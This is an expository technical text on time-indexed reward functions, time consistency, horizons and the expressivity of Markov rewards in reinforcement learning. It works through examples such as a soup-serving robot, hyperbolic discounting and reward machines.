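The discounted default has a splitting law of its own, which we can recover from the general one. Suppose there is no horizon and R(t) is γ^t times a single stationary reward. Starting a history at t0 rather than at 0 multiplies each of its terms by γ^t0, so U(t0, h) = γ^t0 U(0, h). Setting t0 = 0 in the splitting law and using this for its last term gives

U(0, h1 ▷ h2) = U(0, h1) + γ^length(h1) U(0, h2).

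We no longer need an offset, because the score from step 0 determines the score from every other step. In Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh's formula, this is the case where the multiplier m is γ at every step.

With a horizon, the relation U(t, h) = γ^t U(0, h) generally fails, even if the rewards before the horizon shrink by a factor of γ per step. Let γ = 0.9 and τ = 4, and take a history with an undiscounted reward of 1 at each of its four steps. Starting from t0 = 0, its score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439. Starting from t0 = 2, only its first two steps fall before the horizon, so its score is 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539. The relation would instead give 0.9² × 3.439, or about 2.786, because it also counts the two rewards after the horizon. The general splitting law still holds, since its proof works for any list of reward functions.

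### Joining late or postponing the task

The start offset t0 means that the robot joins the task t0 steps late, not that the whole task happens t0 steps later. The robot misses the first t0 reward functions, and the horizon stays where it was. The robot is like a worker who arrives two hours into a shift, rather than one whose employer schedules the whole shift two hours later.

Postponing a task by d steps requires a new time-bounded utility function. Its horizon is τ + d, and its list begins with d reward functions that are zero everywhere, followed by R(0), R(1) and so on. With d = 2, the reward for the soup moves from step 3 to step 5. The table compares the resulting scores for the two histories above.

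| | Reward functions from the start of the history | (Hall, move), (Kitchen, stay) | (Hall, stay), (Hall, stay), (Hall, move), (Kitchen, stay) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original task, from t0 = 0 | R(0), R(1), R(2), R(3) | 0 | 7 |
| Original task, from t0 = 2 | R(2), R(3) | 5 | 2 |
| Postponed task, from t0 = 0 | 0, 0, R(0), R(1), R(2), R(3) | 0 | 0 |
| Postponed task, from t0 = 2 | R(0), R(1), R(2), R(3) | 0 | 7 |

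The four-step history scores 0 in the postponed task from t0 = 0 because the robot leaves the Hall just as being there begins to earn rewards, and reaches the Kitchen two steps before the soup does. If the robot first waited in the Hall for two extra steps, it would score 7.

A postponed task scored from its new start always gets the original scores, so if U′ is the utility function postponed by d, then U′(t0 + d, h) = U(t0, h). Economists have a related idea for choices between dated rewards. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), drawing on work by Halevy, describes preferences that rank the rewards the same way if we move both the rewards and the moment of choosing by the same amount. Postponement moves both the rewards and the start of the history, but late entry may change the ranking because it moves only the start.

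Entering late undoes an equal postponement only if the postponement comes first. Putting a zero in front of a sequence is called a unilateral shift, which *Non-Archimedean Shift Operators* (2010) writes as (x0, x1, x2, …) → (0, x0, x1, x2, …). The backward shift drops the first entry, as entering one step late does. *Biisometric operators and biorthogonal sequences* (2019) notes that shifting forward and then backward restores the original sequence, but that the forward shift can't produce every sequence. For the robot, postponing the task by two steps and then entering two steps late gives back R(0), R(1), R(2), R(3). Reversing the order gives 0, 0, R(2), R(3), and the four-step history scores 5 because the rewards for the first two steps in the Hall are gone.

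Whether a designer should postpone the rewards depends on what else is delayed. In Chen and colleagues' model, both the rewards and the rules for what happens next can change from step to step, and postponing the rewards doesn't change the rules. If the cook puts the pan on two steps late, the designer should also postpone the reward for the soup by two steps. If only the robot is late, the soup is still ready at step 3, and postponing the reward would mean rewarding the robot for taking the pan off the heat at step 5, when the soup may have burned.

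## Keeping preferences consistent as time passes

At step 0 the robot prefers two steps in the Hall, but at step 2 it prefers a trip to the Kitchen, so its preferences seem to change. Reversals like this make people suspicious of rewards that change with time, because an agent with shifting preferences may abandon a plan halfway.

If the robot starts in the Hall at step 0, its best plan is to stay for two steps, cross to the Kitchen, and then stay there. At step 2, crossing and staying in the Kitchen is still the best it can do. Its preferences therefore have *time consistency*, which means that a plan it judges best now will still be judged best when the later steps arrive. Preferences usually lack this consistency when the weight of a reward depends on how far away it is, rather than on the time step at which it arrives.

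### How a plan comes apart

Many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, use this as an example of a preference reversal. One model that produces it is *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a payment d weeks away the weight 1/(1 + κd), where κ sets how quickly the weight falls. With κ = 1, and counting three years as 156 weeks, the two payments have these values:

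| Weeks until the $20 | Value of the $20 | Value of the $50, three weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 156 | 0.127 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.57 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 20 | 12.5 |

The person plans to wait for the $50 but starts to prefer the $20 a week before it arrives. A trader could exploit this by offering, three years ahead, to swap the $20 for $49 arriving three weeks after it. The person would gladly accept. On the day the $20 would have arrived, the person would also swap the promised $49 for $19 in cash, and so end up $1 worse off after two voluntary trades.

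Exponential discounting prevents the reversal. With a discount factor of γ per week, the $50 is worth 50γ³/20 times as much as the $20, however far away both payments are. At γ = 0.9 this ratio is about 1.82, so the person always prefers to wait. At γ = 0.7 it is about 0.86, so they always prefer the $20.

The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that if discounting depends only on the delay from the present, only exponential discounting guarantees time consistency. Strotz worked in continuous time, but the argument is simpler in discrete steps. Let d(n) be the positive weight of a reward n steps away. A reward n + 1 steps away then counts d(n + 1)/d(n) times as much as an equal reward n steps away. As time passes, both rewards get closer and n falls. If the ratio changes along the way, the ranking flips for some pair of reward sizes. So the ratio must be the same number γ for every n,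 which gives d(n) = γ^n d(0). No discounting is the case γ = 1.

### Weights that change with the agent's age

Strotz's result doesn't apply directly to a time-bounded utility function, whose rewards depend on the time step. Lattimore and Hutter prove a more general result that lets an agent use a completely different set of weights at each age. They want to allow for agents that become more farsighted, as people do when they grow up and start to think about retirement.

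Let w_k(t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Numbering the steps from 0, Lattimore and Hutter's theorem is that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

w_k(t) = α_k w_0(t) for every t ≥ k.

In other words, growing older may multiply all the remaining weights by the same number, but may not change their proportions.

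The "if" direction is easy to prove. Suppose a plan from step k onwards has expected rewards r(k), r(k + 1), and so on. At step k, the agent values the plan at

Σ w_k(t) r(t) = Σ α_k w_0(t) r(t) = α_k Σ w_0(t) r(t), summed over t ≥ k.

The last sum is the value of the same plan under the weights from step 0. Multiplying every plan's value by the same positive number doesn't change which plan has the highest value, so the agent at step k agrees with the agent at step 0.

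Exponential discounting measured from the present satisfies the condition, because γ^(t−k) = γ^(−k) γ^t, so α_k = γ^(−k). With γ = 0.9, the agent at step 10 values each remaining reward about 2.87 times as highly as it did at step 0, but ranks its options the same way.

For the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter construct a choice on which the agent disagrees with its earlier self. Suppose the weight of step t2 relative to an earlier step t1 changes as the agent ages. The agent chooses between a reward of r at t1 and a reward of 1 at t2, where r lies between the old and new relative weights. The old and new weights then favor different rewards. In the hyperbolic example, the relative weight is 157/160, or about 0.98, three years ahead and 0.25 on the day. The ratio of the payments, 20/50 = 0.4, lies between them.

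### Why a fixed clock meets the condition

In a time-bounded utility function, the reward for step t depends on t, not on when the robot evaluates it. The soup at step 3 is worth 5 whether the robot considers it at step 0 or at step 2. In the notation above, w_k(t) is 1 if t < τ and 0 otherwise, for every k, so the condition holds with α_k = 1. Lattimore and Hutter call this a fixed lifetime.

This argument holds even if the values in R change from step to step, because the theorem covers environments whose rewards vary over time. The splitting law leads to the same conclusion, because the completed part of a history only adds a constant to the total. Both arguments assume that the robot knows the clock reading.

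If the list of reward functions never ends, we need a further condition. Dalrymple's post requires the rewards to be *bounded by an integrable nonnegative function of time*. With discrete steps, this means that every reward at step t is at most b(t) in absolute value, where the bounds b(t) have a finite sum.

Suppose a robot can earn 1/(t + 1) at each step t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the robot gets the same infinite score whether it works from the start or wastes the first thousand steps, even though its weights don't change with age. If it could instead earn 1/(t + 1)² at each step, the total would be about 1.64, and it would lose almost all of that by wasting the first thousand steps. A finite horizon of τ steps makes it unnecessary to require that the sum converge, because the sum of τ finite numbers is always finite.

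### What a time-indexed list gives up

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties that economists often treat as one. Each requires a preference between two dated rewards to stay the same under a different kind of shift.

- *Stationarity*: we move both rewards later by the same amount, but the moment of judging stays put.
- *Time invariance*: we move both rewards and the moment of judging by the same amount.
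- *Time consistency*: we move only the moment of judging.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. For example, suppose a preference is time-invariant and time-consistent. Time invariance lets us move both the rewards and the moment of judging forward by ten days without changing the preference. Time consistency then lets us move the moment of judging back by ten days, again without changing the preference. Overall, only the rewards have moved, so the preference is stationary.

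The same tests apply to the robot's choice between two steps in the Hall and a trip to the Kitchen. At step 0, the robot prefers the Hall by 2 to 0 for a start at step 0, but the Kitchen by 5 to 2 for a start at step 2, so stationarity fails. At step 2, it prefers the Kitchen for an immediate start, whereas at step 0 it preferred the Hall, so time invariance fails too. Time consistency holds because the robot prefers the Kitchen for a start at step 2 whether it judges at step 0 or at step 2.

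| | Exponential discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | The robot's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationarity | holds | fails | fails |
| Time invariance | holds | holds | fails |
| Time consistency | holds | fails | holds |

Even a list that repeats a single reward function can fail the first two tests because of the horizon. With τ = 4, a reward of 2 at step 3 is better than a reward of 1 at step 2. If we move both one step later, the reward of 2 falls at step 4 and is not counted, so the reward of 1 is better.

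The distinction between stationarity and time consistency also matters for people's choices. Halevy asked first-year students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $100 immediately and various amounts a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and various amounts in five. Four weeks later, they faced the second choice again, with the $100 now available immediately. (Most were paid according to similar choices with $10.) More than half the students were time-consistent, but only three quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent students also made stationary choices. A single session of questions can test only stationarity, so it is a poor guide to whether someone will stick to a plan. Halevy suggests that an unexpected need for cash may explain some of the changes over time.

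### Should the clock matter?

Violating stationarity doesn't by itself make anyone exploitable, though I would expect the threat of exploitation to be an economist's strongest argument for stationarity.

Someone might prefer $100 now to $120 next week, yet be willing to wait the extra week for the $120 if both payments were pushed back a year. Callender (2023) points out in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* that nobody can exploit this person if they still choose to wait when the year is up.

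Callender therefore defends stationarity from *temporal neutrality* instead, the view that when a good thing happens has no importance in itself. In its *tensed* form, it makes no difference whether an event is past, present or future, so preferences can't change just because the present has moved. This is time consistency. In its *tenseless* form, the calendar date makes no difference either, which gives time invariance. Anyone who accepts both forms must accept stationarity, which implies exponential discounting when combined with the standard axioms for choices between dated rewards.

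The argument is valid, so anyone who uses a time-indexed list has to reject one of its premises, most obviously tenseless neutrality. Callender admits that this premise looks implausible, since anniversaries and wars happen on particular dates. Strotz's example was champagne for a birthday, which is worth much less if it arrives late. A defender of neutrality can reply that the champagne's value depends on the birthday rather than the date, because if we moved the birthday, the best delivery date would move with it. Callender doubts that we can always separate an event from its date, and prefers to count any importance of the date as part of the value of the outcome.

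This reply works well for the soup, whose reward the designer would move if the cook started late. The horizon is harder to justify this way. Watching the door earns 1 at step 3 and nothing at step 4, even if the door needs watching just as much then. A colleague taking over at step 4 would be a reason for the difference other than the time itself. But if the designer simply wants the robot's task to end, there is no such reason, and the list violates tenseless neutrality. Temporal neutrality, however, is a view about what is good for a person over a lifetime, and a designer can give a robot a four-step shift without claiming that step 4 matters less to anyone.

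Some failures of stationarity come from leaving out context. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, imagines someone who likes wine occasionally but not every day. They had none yesterday and want some today. They don't want any in ten days, because they know they will have some in nine. This violates stationarity, but the person won't disagree with their later self about day ten. Schwarz argues that Halevy's time invariance leaves out what happens before and after the dated reward, although Halevy says that the framework makes no such assumption. A designer can fix this by recording in the state whether the person had wine yesterday. A single reward function can then represent the preference without tracking the time.

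### Fixed and sliding horizons

A finite horizon guarantees time consistency only if it doesn't move as time passes. Suppose two agents can each cash a prize once, at any step k, for a reward of k + 1. One has a fixed horizon of τ = 5. The other has a *sliding horizon* of 2 steps, as in receding-horizon control, so it always counts only the current step and the next one.

| Step | Prize if cashed now | Plan with fixed τ = 5 | Plan with a sliding horizon of 2 |
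| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | cash at step 4 for 5 | cash at step 1 for 2 |
| 1 | 2 | cash at step 4 for 5 | cash at step 2 for 3 |
| 2 | 3 | cash at step 4 for 5 | cash at step 3 for 4 |
| 3 | 4 | cash at step 4 for 5 | cash at step 4 for 5 |
| 4 | 5 | cash now for 5 | cash at step 5 for 6 |

The first agent makes one plan and carries it out. The second always plans to cash the prize at the next step, so it waits forever and gets 0. It violates Lattimore and Hutter's condition because it gives a reward at step 2 a weight of 0 when planning at step 0 and a weight of 1 when planning at step 1, and no multiplier turns 0 into 1.

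The waiting doesn't depend on the prize growing without limit. In Lattimore and Hutter's original version, the prize is worth 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and never reaches 1, but an agent with a sliding horizon of 2 still waits forever. An exponential discounter eventually cashes even the unbounded prize. With γ = 0.9, steps 8 and 9 are equally good times to cash it, each giving a discounted value of about 3.87.

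An agent that knows about its own inconsistency can do a little better. Lattimore and Hutter treat its later selves as other players in a game. If the agent expects to cash the prize at the next step, it waits, and if it expects not to, it cashes the prize now. The plans its selves can agree on therefore alternate between waiting and cashing. The best plan for the agent at step 0 is to wait once and cash the prize at step 1, which gets it 2. That is better than nothing but less than the 5 that the agent with the fixed horizon gets.

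Sliding horizons are still common, for instance in game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think sliding horizons rarely cause serious trouble there because most games don't reward endless delay. They also prove that a long enough horizon does little harm if the underlying weights are time-consistent and have a finite total. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and a horizon of 50 steps, their bound limits the loss from changing plans to about 0.05, out of a possible total of nearly 10.

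### Choosing where the horizon goes

With τ = 1,000, the agent with the fixed horizon would wait until step 999 to cash its prize. It would be consistent, but the designer might have wanted the money sooner. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) has the same problem choosing a horizon for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that learns to act in an unknown environment. He regards the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. If the designer knows the agent's lifetime, a fixed horizon at the end of it is correct. But how long people want to run an agent often depends on how well it does, so they rarely know its lifetime in advance. Discounting is also arbitrary, because someone still has to choose γ.

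Removing the horizon can be worse. Hutter imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work, and earns 1 for each day of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and take the other 100 off. Repeatedly working for two days and taking four off would earn only about 73. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, it should work for the first 100. As the lifetime grows without limit, the agent puts off its holiday indefinitely and earns nothing. A fixed last day prevents this delay, which occurs even though the agent's preference for larger totals is consistent over time.

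Hutter also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, since people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. A sharp cut-off at twice the agent's age moves as the agent gets older, so it fails Lattimore and Hutter's condition. Weights such as 1/t², with steps numbered from 1, satisfy the condition because they depend only on the step number. They also make the agent more farsighted with age. About half the remaining weight falls within the next 10 steps at step 10, and within the next 100 steps at step 100.

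Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats fixed horizons and endless discounting together. Each step t has a fixed weight γ_t, and Γ_t is the total weight from step t onwards. A finite horizon is the case where Γ_t reaches zero. Leike divides the value of a plan at step t by Γ_t, which keeps values between 0 and 1 if the rewards are in that range. The factor 1/Γ_t is an example of the multiplier α_k in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, so it doesn't affect the ranking of plans. Once Γ_t is zero, the division is impossible, and Leike sets every plan's value to 0.

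Leike also defines an *effective horizon*, the number of steps an agent must look ahead to cover all but a chosen fraction of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.9, covering 90 per cent takes 22 steps, however many steps have already passed. With 100 equally weighted steps and a fixed end, it takes 90 steps at the start and 9 when 10 steps remain.

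## Checking whether a single stationary reward would do

A list of reward functions takes longer to write than a single function, and software often needs a single one. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, require a reward that depends only on the latest step. A designer can check in three steps whether a list is worth the extra work.

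1. Look for a stationary reward on the existing states that makes the right behaviour best. If there is one, use it.
2. If there isn't, see whether the state includes the clock reading, or could include it. A stationary reward on such states can do everything that a list can.
3. Check whether the goal depends on what the agent did earlier. If it does, even a list may not be enough, and the state needs some memory.

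### When one reward function fails

The smallest example where a stationary reward fails has one state, two actions a and b, and two steps. Suppose we want "a then b" to score strictly higher than every other history, using a stationary reward r and a discount factor γ. Beating "a then a" requires γr(b) > γr(a), and so r(b) > r(a). Beating "b then b" requires r(a) > r(b). No reward satisfies both conditions, whatever the value of γ.

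Two reward functions, one for each step, solve the problem. Suppose R(0) gives 1 for a, R(1) gives 1 for b, and everything else earns 0. Then "a then b" scores 2, "a then a" and "b then b" score 1, and "b then a" scores 0.

The robot with the soup has the same problem. Its best history from the Hall scores 7, and we can compare that history with ones in which the robot leaves the Hall one step earlier or later.

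| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave early | (Hall, stay) | (Hall, move) | (Kitchen, stay) | (Kitchen, stay) |
| Best history | (Hall, stay) | (Hall, stay) | (Hall, move) | (Kitchen, stay) |
| Leave late | (Hall, stay) | (Hall, stay) | (Hall, stay) | (Hall, move) |

The early and late histories together contain four (Hall, stay) pairs, two (Hall, move) pairs and two (Kitchen, stay) pairs, twice as many of each as the best history. Under an undiscounted stationary reward, the best history's score is therefore the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. With discounting, its score is still a weighted average of theirs, (γ × early + late)/(1 + γ), so the same limit applies. No stationary reward on the two rooms can therefore make leaving at the right time strictly best.

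A single stationary reward is enough for the coffee errand. The reward for pouring is the same at every step, and with an infinite horizon and any discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the best policy is still to go to the office and stay there.

### Getting the best behaviour right, or the whole ranking

If the designer cares only about the best behaviour and wants it to be one particular rule from states to actions, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a stationary reward of 1 for following the rule and −1 for breaking it is enough. Over an infinite discounted horizon, a stationary reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the state, so behaviour that requires different actions in the same state can't be the only optimum.

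With a fixed horizon, a single reward function can produce different actions in the same room, depending on how many steps are left. Suppose staying in the Hall earns 3, staying in the Kitchen earns 1, and moving earns nothing. A robot in the Kitchen with two steps left should move, for a total of 3 instead of 2. With one step left, it should stay, for 1 instead of 0. A designer who sees the behaviour change over time should therefore try one reward function with a horizon before writing a separate one for each step.

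*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a routine calculation for finding a stationary reward that fits a task. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. With γ fixed, a history's score is a weighted sum of the rewards for its state-action pairs, so "this history beats that one" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming then finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by some positive margin, or shows that none exist. The robot's problem has four unknown rewards and fifteen rival histories from the Hall. The two rivals in the table are enough to rule out a positive margin.

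The calculation takes polynomial time if the rewards may be any real numbers. If they must come from a fixed finite set, the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The result also applies only to the environment used in the calculation. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all.

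To see how often the search fails, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were harder to express. Random sets are not much like the tasks people choose, so the experiment mainly shows that failures aren't limited to specially built examples.

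A reward can also get the best behaviour right and the rest of the ranking wrong. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines someone who walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up, and Pitis also assigns values to several routes with jumps. If γ = 0.9, the state is the current path, and the rewards are fitted to all the other routes, then staying on the high path forever comes out at −30 and staying on the middle path at −20, so their order is reversed. No γ below 1 gives rewards that fit all the values.

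Pitis also proves that, for every γ below 1, some stationary reward makes the right policy optimal and gives it the right value, so only inferior policies get wrong values. Whether those errors matter depends on how close the agent gets to the best policy. Subramani and colleagues argue for comparing whole rankings of policies because training may never reach the best one, and the ranking of the others then determines what the agent learns.

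If the walk had a last step, a list of reward functions, one for each step, could correct the value of the high path. The walker can't climb, so if it walks along the high path at the last step, it has been there throughout. An extra reward for walking along the high path at that step would change only that history's score.

### Moving the clock into the state

Suppose the robot can read a clock on the wall that counts the steps. The state is now a room together with a clock reading, such as (Hall, 2), which we call a *clock-augmented state*. We can turn any time-bounded utility function (τ, R) into a stationary reward r on these states.

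- The states are all the pairs (s, t) with t from 0 to τ − 1, plus one more state called *end*.
- If action a leads from s to s′ in the original problem, it now leads from (s, t) to (s′, t + 1) with the same probability. At t = τ − 1 every action leads to *end*, which is *absorbing*, meaning that no action leaves it.
- The reward r((s, t), a) is R(t)(s, a), and every action in *end* earns 0.

The scores agree for any history h that starts in the state (s, t0), which now includes the start offset t0. At position k the clock reading is t0 + k, so the reward is R(t0 + k)(h(k)). From position τ − t0 onwards the state is *end* and the reward is zero. The total is therefore the padded sum that defines U(t0, h), even if the run never stops. The probabilities are the same as before, so the expected scores agree too.

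To translate back, take a stationary reward r on clock-augmented states that is zero in *end*. Let τ be the number of clock readings and set R(t)(s, a) = r((s, t), a). If r comes with a discount factor γ, set R(t)(s, a) = γ^t r((s, t), a) instead.

If the software requires a discount factor γ below 1, the designer can divide each reward by γ^t in advance so that discounting restores the intended value. With γ = 0.9, the soup's reward becomes 5/0.729, or about 6.86. A run that starts at t0 scores U(t0, h)/γ^t0, which ranks histories the same way as U(t0, h).

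The robot's two rooms and four steps give nine states, including *end*, and eighteen rewards. Sixteen of them are the entries in the original table and the other two are zeros.

The state may already contain the current time step. For example, if the state records how many steps the pan has been on the heat, and the cook always puts it on at step 0, that number equals the current time step. The designer can then use a stationary reward without adding a clock to the state. If the cook sometimes starts late, the number no longer determines the time step, although it may better predict when the soup is ready.

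So the choice between a list and clock-augmented states is one of convenience. The list has the advantage of keeping the rewards separate from the transition probabilities, and it needs a smaller transition table. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the full original table has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 entries. Adding the clock gives 201 states, including *end*, and a table of 201 × 4 × 201 = 161,604 entries. Nearly all of these are zero, and a program can generate the rest, but a general-purpose solver that doesn't exploit this pattern may do a lot of unnecessary work.

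With the list, a designer can also lengthen the horizon, postpone the rewards or try different reward functions in the same two rooms without rebuilding the states. The other form encodes the horizon in the number of copies of each room.

The advantage of clock-augmented states is that they make it obvious that the robot needs to know the time. The best plan is to stay in the Hall at step 1 and leave at step 2, and a robot that sees only the room can't follow it. The robot also needs to know the time when the designer writes a list of rewards, but this is easy to forget because the t in R(t) seems to concern only the rewards.

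### Goals that no list can express

Return to one state, two actions and two steps, and suppose the goal is "repeat your first choice". Both "a then a" and "b then b" should beat both of the histories that switch. Write U(aa) for the score of "a then a", and so on. Under any list,

U(aa) + U(bb) = R(0)(a) + R(1)(a) + R(0)(b) + R(1)(b) = U(ab) + U(ba).

If both repeating histories scored higher than both switching ones, the left side would be larger than the right. Therefore, no list can express the goal. A list can make "a then a" best, but then switching to a is still better after starting with b.

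The same argument gives a quick test for larger problems. If two good histories are in the same state at the same step, swapping everything that happens from that step on leaves the sum of their scores unchanged, by the splitting law. If both of the resulting histories should be worse than both of the originals, no list will work.

Abel and colleagues use the opposite goal, in which an agent passes through two states and must choose a different action in each. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever it chooses. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains the failure by showing that if two policies are both optimal, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too. So if always going left and always going up are both optimal, a policy that goes left in some cells and up in others must also be optimal, even though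 it violates the goal. A list of reward functions, one for each step, has the same limitation, because the best action at a given state and step doesn't depend on what the policy would do elsewhere.

A list of reward functions, one for each step, can't require an agent to choose at random either. A player of rock, paper, scissors may want to use each move a third of the time. But the expected score of a random choice is an average of the expected scores of the three moves, so always playing at least one of them would do as well. The random policy can therefore be optimal, but never the only optimal policy.

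A stationary reward can handle the problem of repeating the first choice, without a clock reading, if the state records that choice. The record is blank until the agent has made the choice. A reward of 1 for each later action that matches the record gives 1 to "a then a" and "b then b", and 0 to the other two histories.

### How many numbers each form needs

A designer might avoid all these restrictions by assigning a number to every history, but that would be a large task, as shown here for 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps.

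| Form | Numbers needed |
| --- | --- |
| One stationary reward | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| A stationary reward with a multiplier for each pair | 2 × 40 = 80 |
| A list of 20 reward functions | 20 × 40 = 800 |
| A utility for every whole history | 40^20, about 1.1 × 10^32 |

The last figure includes sequences that can't happen. If the agent always starts in the same state and its actions always have the same effects, only 4^20 histories are possible, which is still about 1.1 trillion.

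*Utility versus Reward function* proves that rewards and utilities are equivalent over a known number of steps. This result belongs in the last row because its rewards may depend on the whole past. It doesn't imply that a list of 800 numbers can express every goal over 20 steps. The goal "repeat your first choice" is a counterexample with only two steps.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a simple way to construct such a history-dependent reward. After each step, the agent receives the utility of the history so far minus the utility of the history before that step. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history because the other terms cancel. They point out that the agent, or whoever supplies the reward, may need to remember the entire past to calculate it. Many other rewards would work equally well, since we can add an amount at one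 step and subtract it at a later one.

The second row is the form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive from memorylessness, where each step adds a reward and multiplies the value of what follows by some factor. Pitis reached much the same form in 2019 as the answer to the cliff example. The factor acts as a discount that depends on the state and action, and Pitis allows it to exceed 1 at some steps as long as the weight on the distant future eventually shrinks to zero.

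A form with more numbers can't always express everything that a form with fewer can. With only the room as the state, a list can represent the robot's preferences, but a multiplier can't, because they aren't memoryless. But a multiplier can also represent preferences that a list can't. Suppose action a earns 2 and doubles whatever follows, while b earns 1 and leaves later rewards unchanged. The four two-step histories then score 6 for "a then a", 4 for "a then b", 3 for "b then a" and 2 for "b then b". A fair coin toss between the first and last averages 4, and one between the middle two averages 3.5. Under any list, the two tosses are worth the same, by the equation above.

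The reward hypothesis is the claim that maximising a sum of rewards can capture every goal. Bowling and colleagues make it precise by asking when preferences over histories come from a stationary reward with multipliers between 0 and 1. The standard axioms for choice under risk guarantee only a utility over whole histories, so Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*, which requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a number from 0 to 1. This number may depend on the step but not on the histories. Preferences come from such a reward exactly when they satisfy all of these axioms.

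The robot with the soup shows how the new axiom can fail. Let A be (Hall, stay), (Hall, move), (Kitchen, stay), and let B be three steps in the Hall. From step 0, A scores 1 and B scores 3. If we put (Hall, stay) in front of each, they score 7 and 4. A's score minus B's changes from −2 to 3, and multiplying −2 by a number between 0 and 1 can't give 3.

The axiom holds once the state includes the clock. The pairs in A and B then include clock readings, which must start at 1 to follow a first step at reading 0. A and B score 6 and 3 on their own, and 7 and 4 with the extra step in front. The difference is 3 in both cases, so the multiplier is 1. "Repeat your first choice" still violates the axiom with the clock in the state, because it requires a state that records the first choice.

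### Two discount factors in one list

Combining several objectives is a common reason for needing to track the time step. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

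| Plan | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent repeats the calculation tomorrow, counting time from that day, it gets the same answer and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

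A list fixes the calendar:

- R(t)(play) = 0.5 × 0.5^t
- R(t)(work) = 0.3 × 0.9^t

At step 0, play earns 0.5 and work earns 0.3. At step 1, play earns 0.25 and work earns 0.27, and work continues to earn more at every later step, so the agent plays once and then works until the horizon. With τ = 4, this earns a total of about 1.232, compared with 1.212 for playing twice and then working. The same construction works for any number of objectives with fixed discount factors. We multiply each objective's reward by its own γ^t and add the results.

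This doesn't contradict the main theorem in the same paper. Pitis proves that no rule for combining arbitrary objectives with different discount factors can satisfy the standard axioms, remain time-consistent, and be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. The proof assumes that preferences from a given state don't depend on the past, but a list of reward functions can give the same state different rewards at different steps.

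Pitis instead proposes adding one number per objective to the state, which is more general than adding the clock. With fixed discount factors, each objective's weight after t steps is γ^t for its own γ, so the clock determines all the weights. But a discount factor may depend on the action, so two histories can reach the same state at the same step with different weights. A list of reward functions, one for each step, can't distinguish these histories.

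Someone who arrives at step 10 might reasonably object that a fixed calendar gives play so little weight, even though the list is consistent. At that step, work earns about 0.105 and play about 0.0005, a ratio of over 200. If the two objectives belong to different people, such as a couple who share a household robot, the more patient person gets their way almost entirely after the first few steps. Pitis discusses this conflict between consistency and fairness to later generations, and suggests a compromise that gives up some consistency.

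### Reward machines

When a goal depends on a few facts about the past, a *reward machine* can track them. It is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. Each step either moves it to another *machine state* or leaves it in the same one, and that transition selects the reward function for the step.

For "repeat your first choice", the machine needs three states: *start*, *chose a* and *chose b*. The first action earns nothing and moves the machine out of *start*. After that, a earns 1 in *chose a*, b earns 1 in *chose b*, and the machine stays in the same state. With 4 actions and 10 environment states, the machine would need 5 states, and the designer would have to specify 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 rewards and 200 next machine states. If the horizon is given separately, the same machine works for 20 steps or 2,000.

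A time-bounded utility function is a reward machine whose transitions don't depend on events. Its states are numbered from 0 to τ, and each step advances it by one state. Leaving state t selects the reward function R(t), and all rewards in state τ are zero. The robot's list becomes a machine with five states. If the machine must also record what happened, its transitions can depend on the robot's actions as well.

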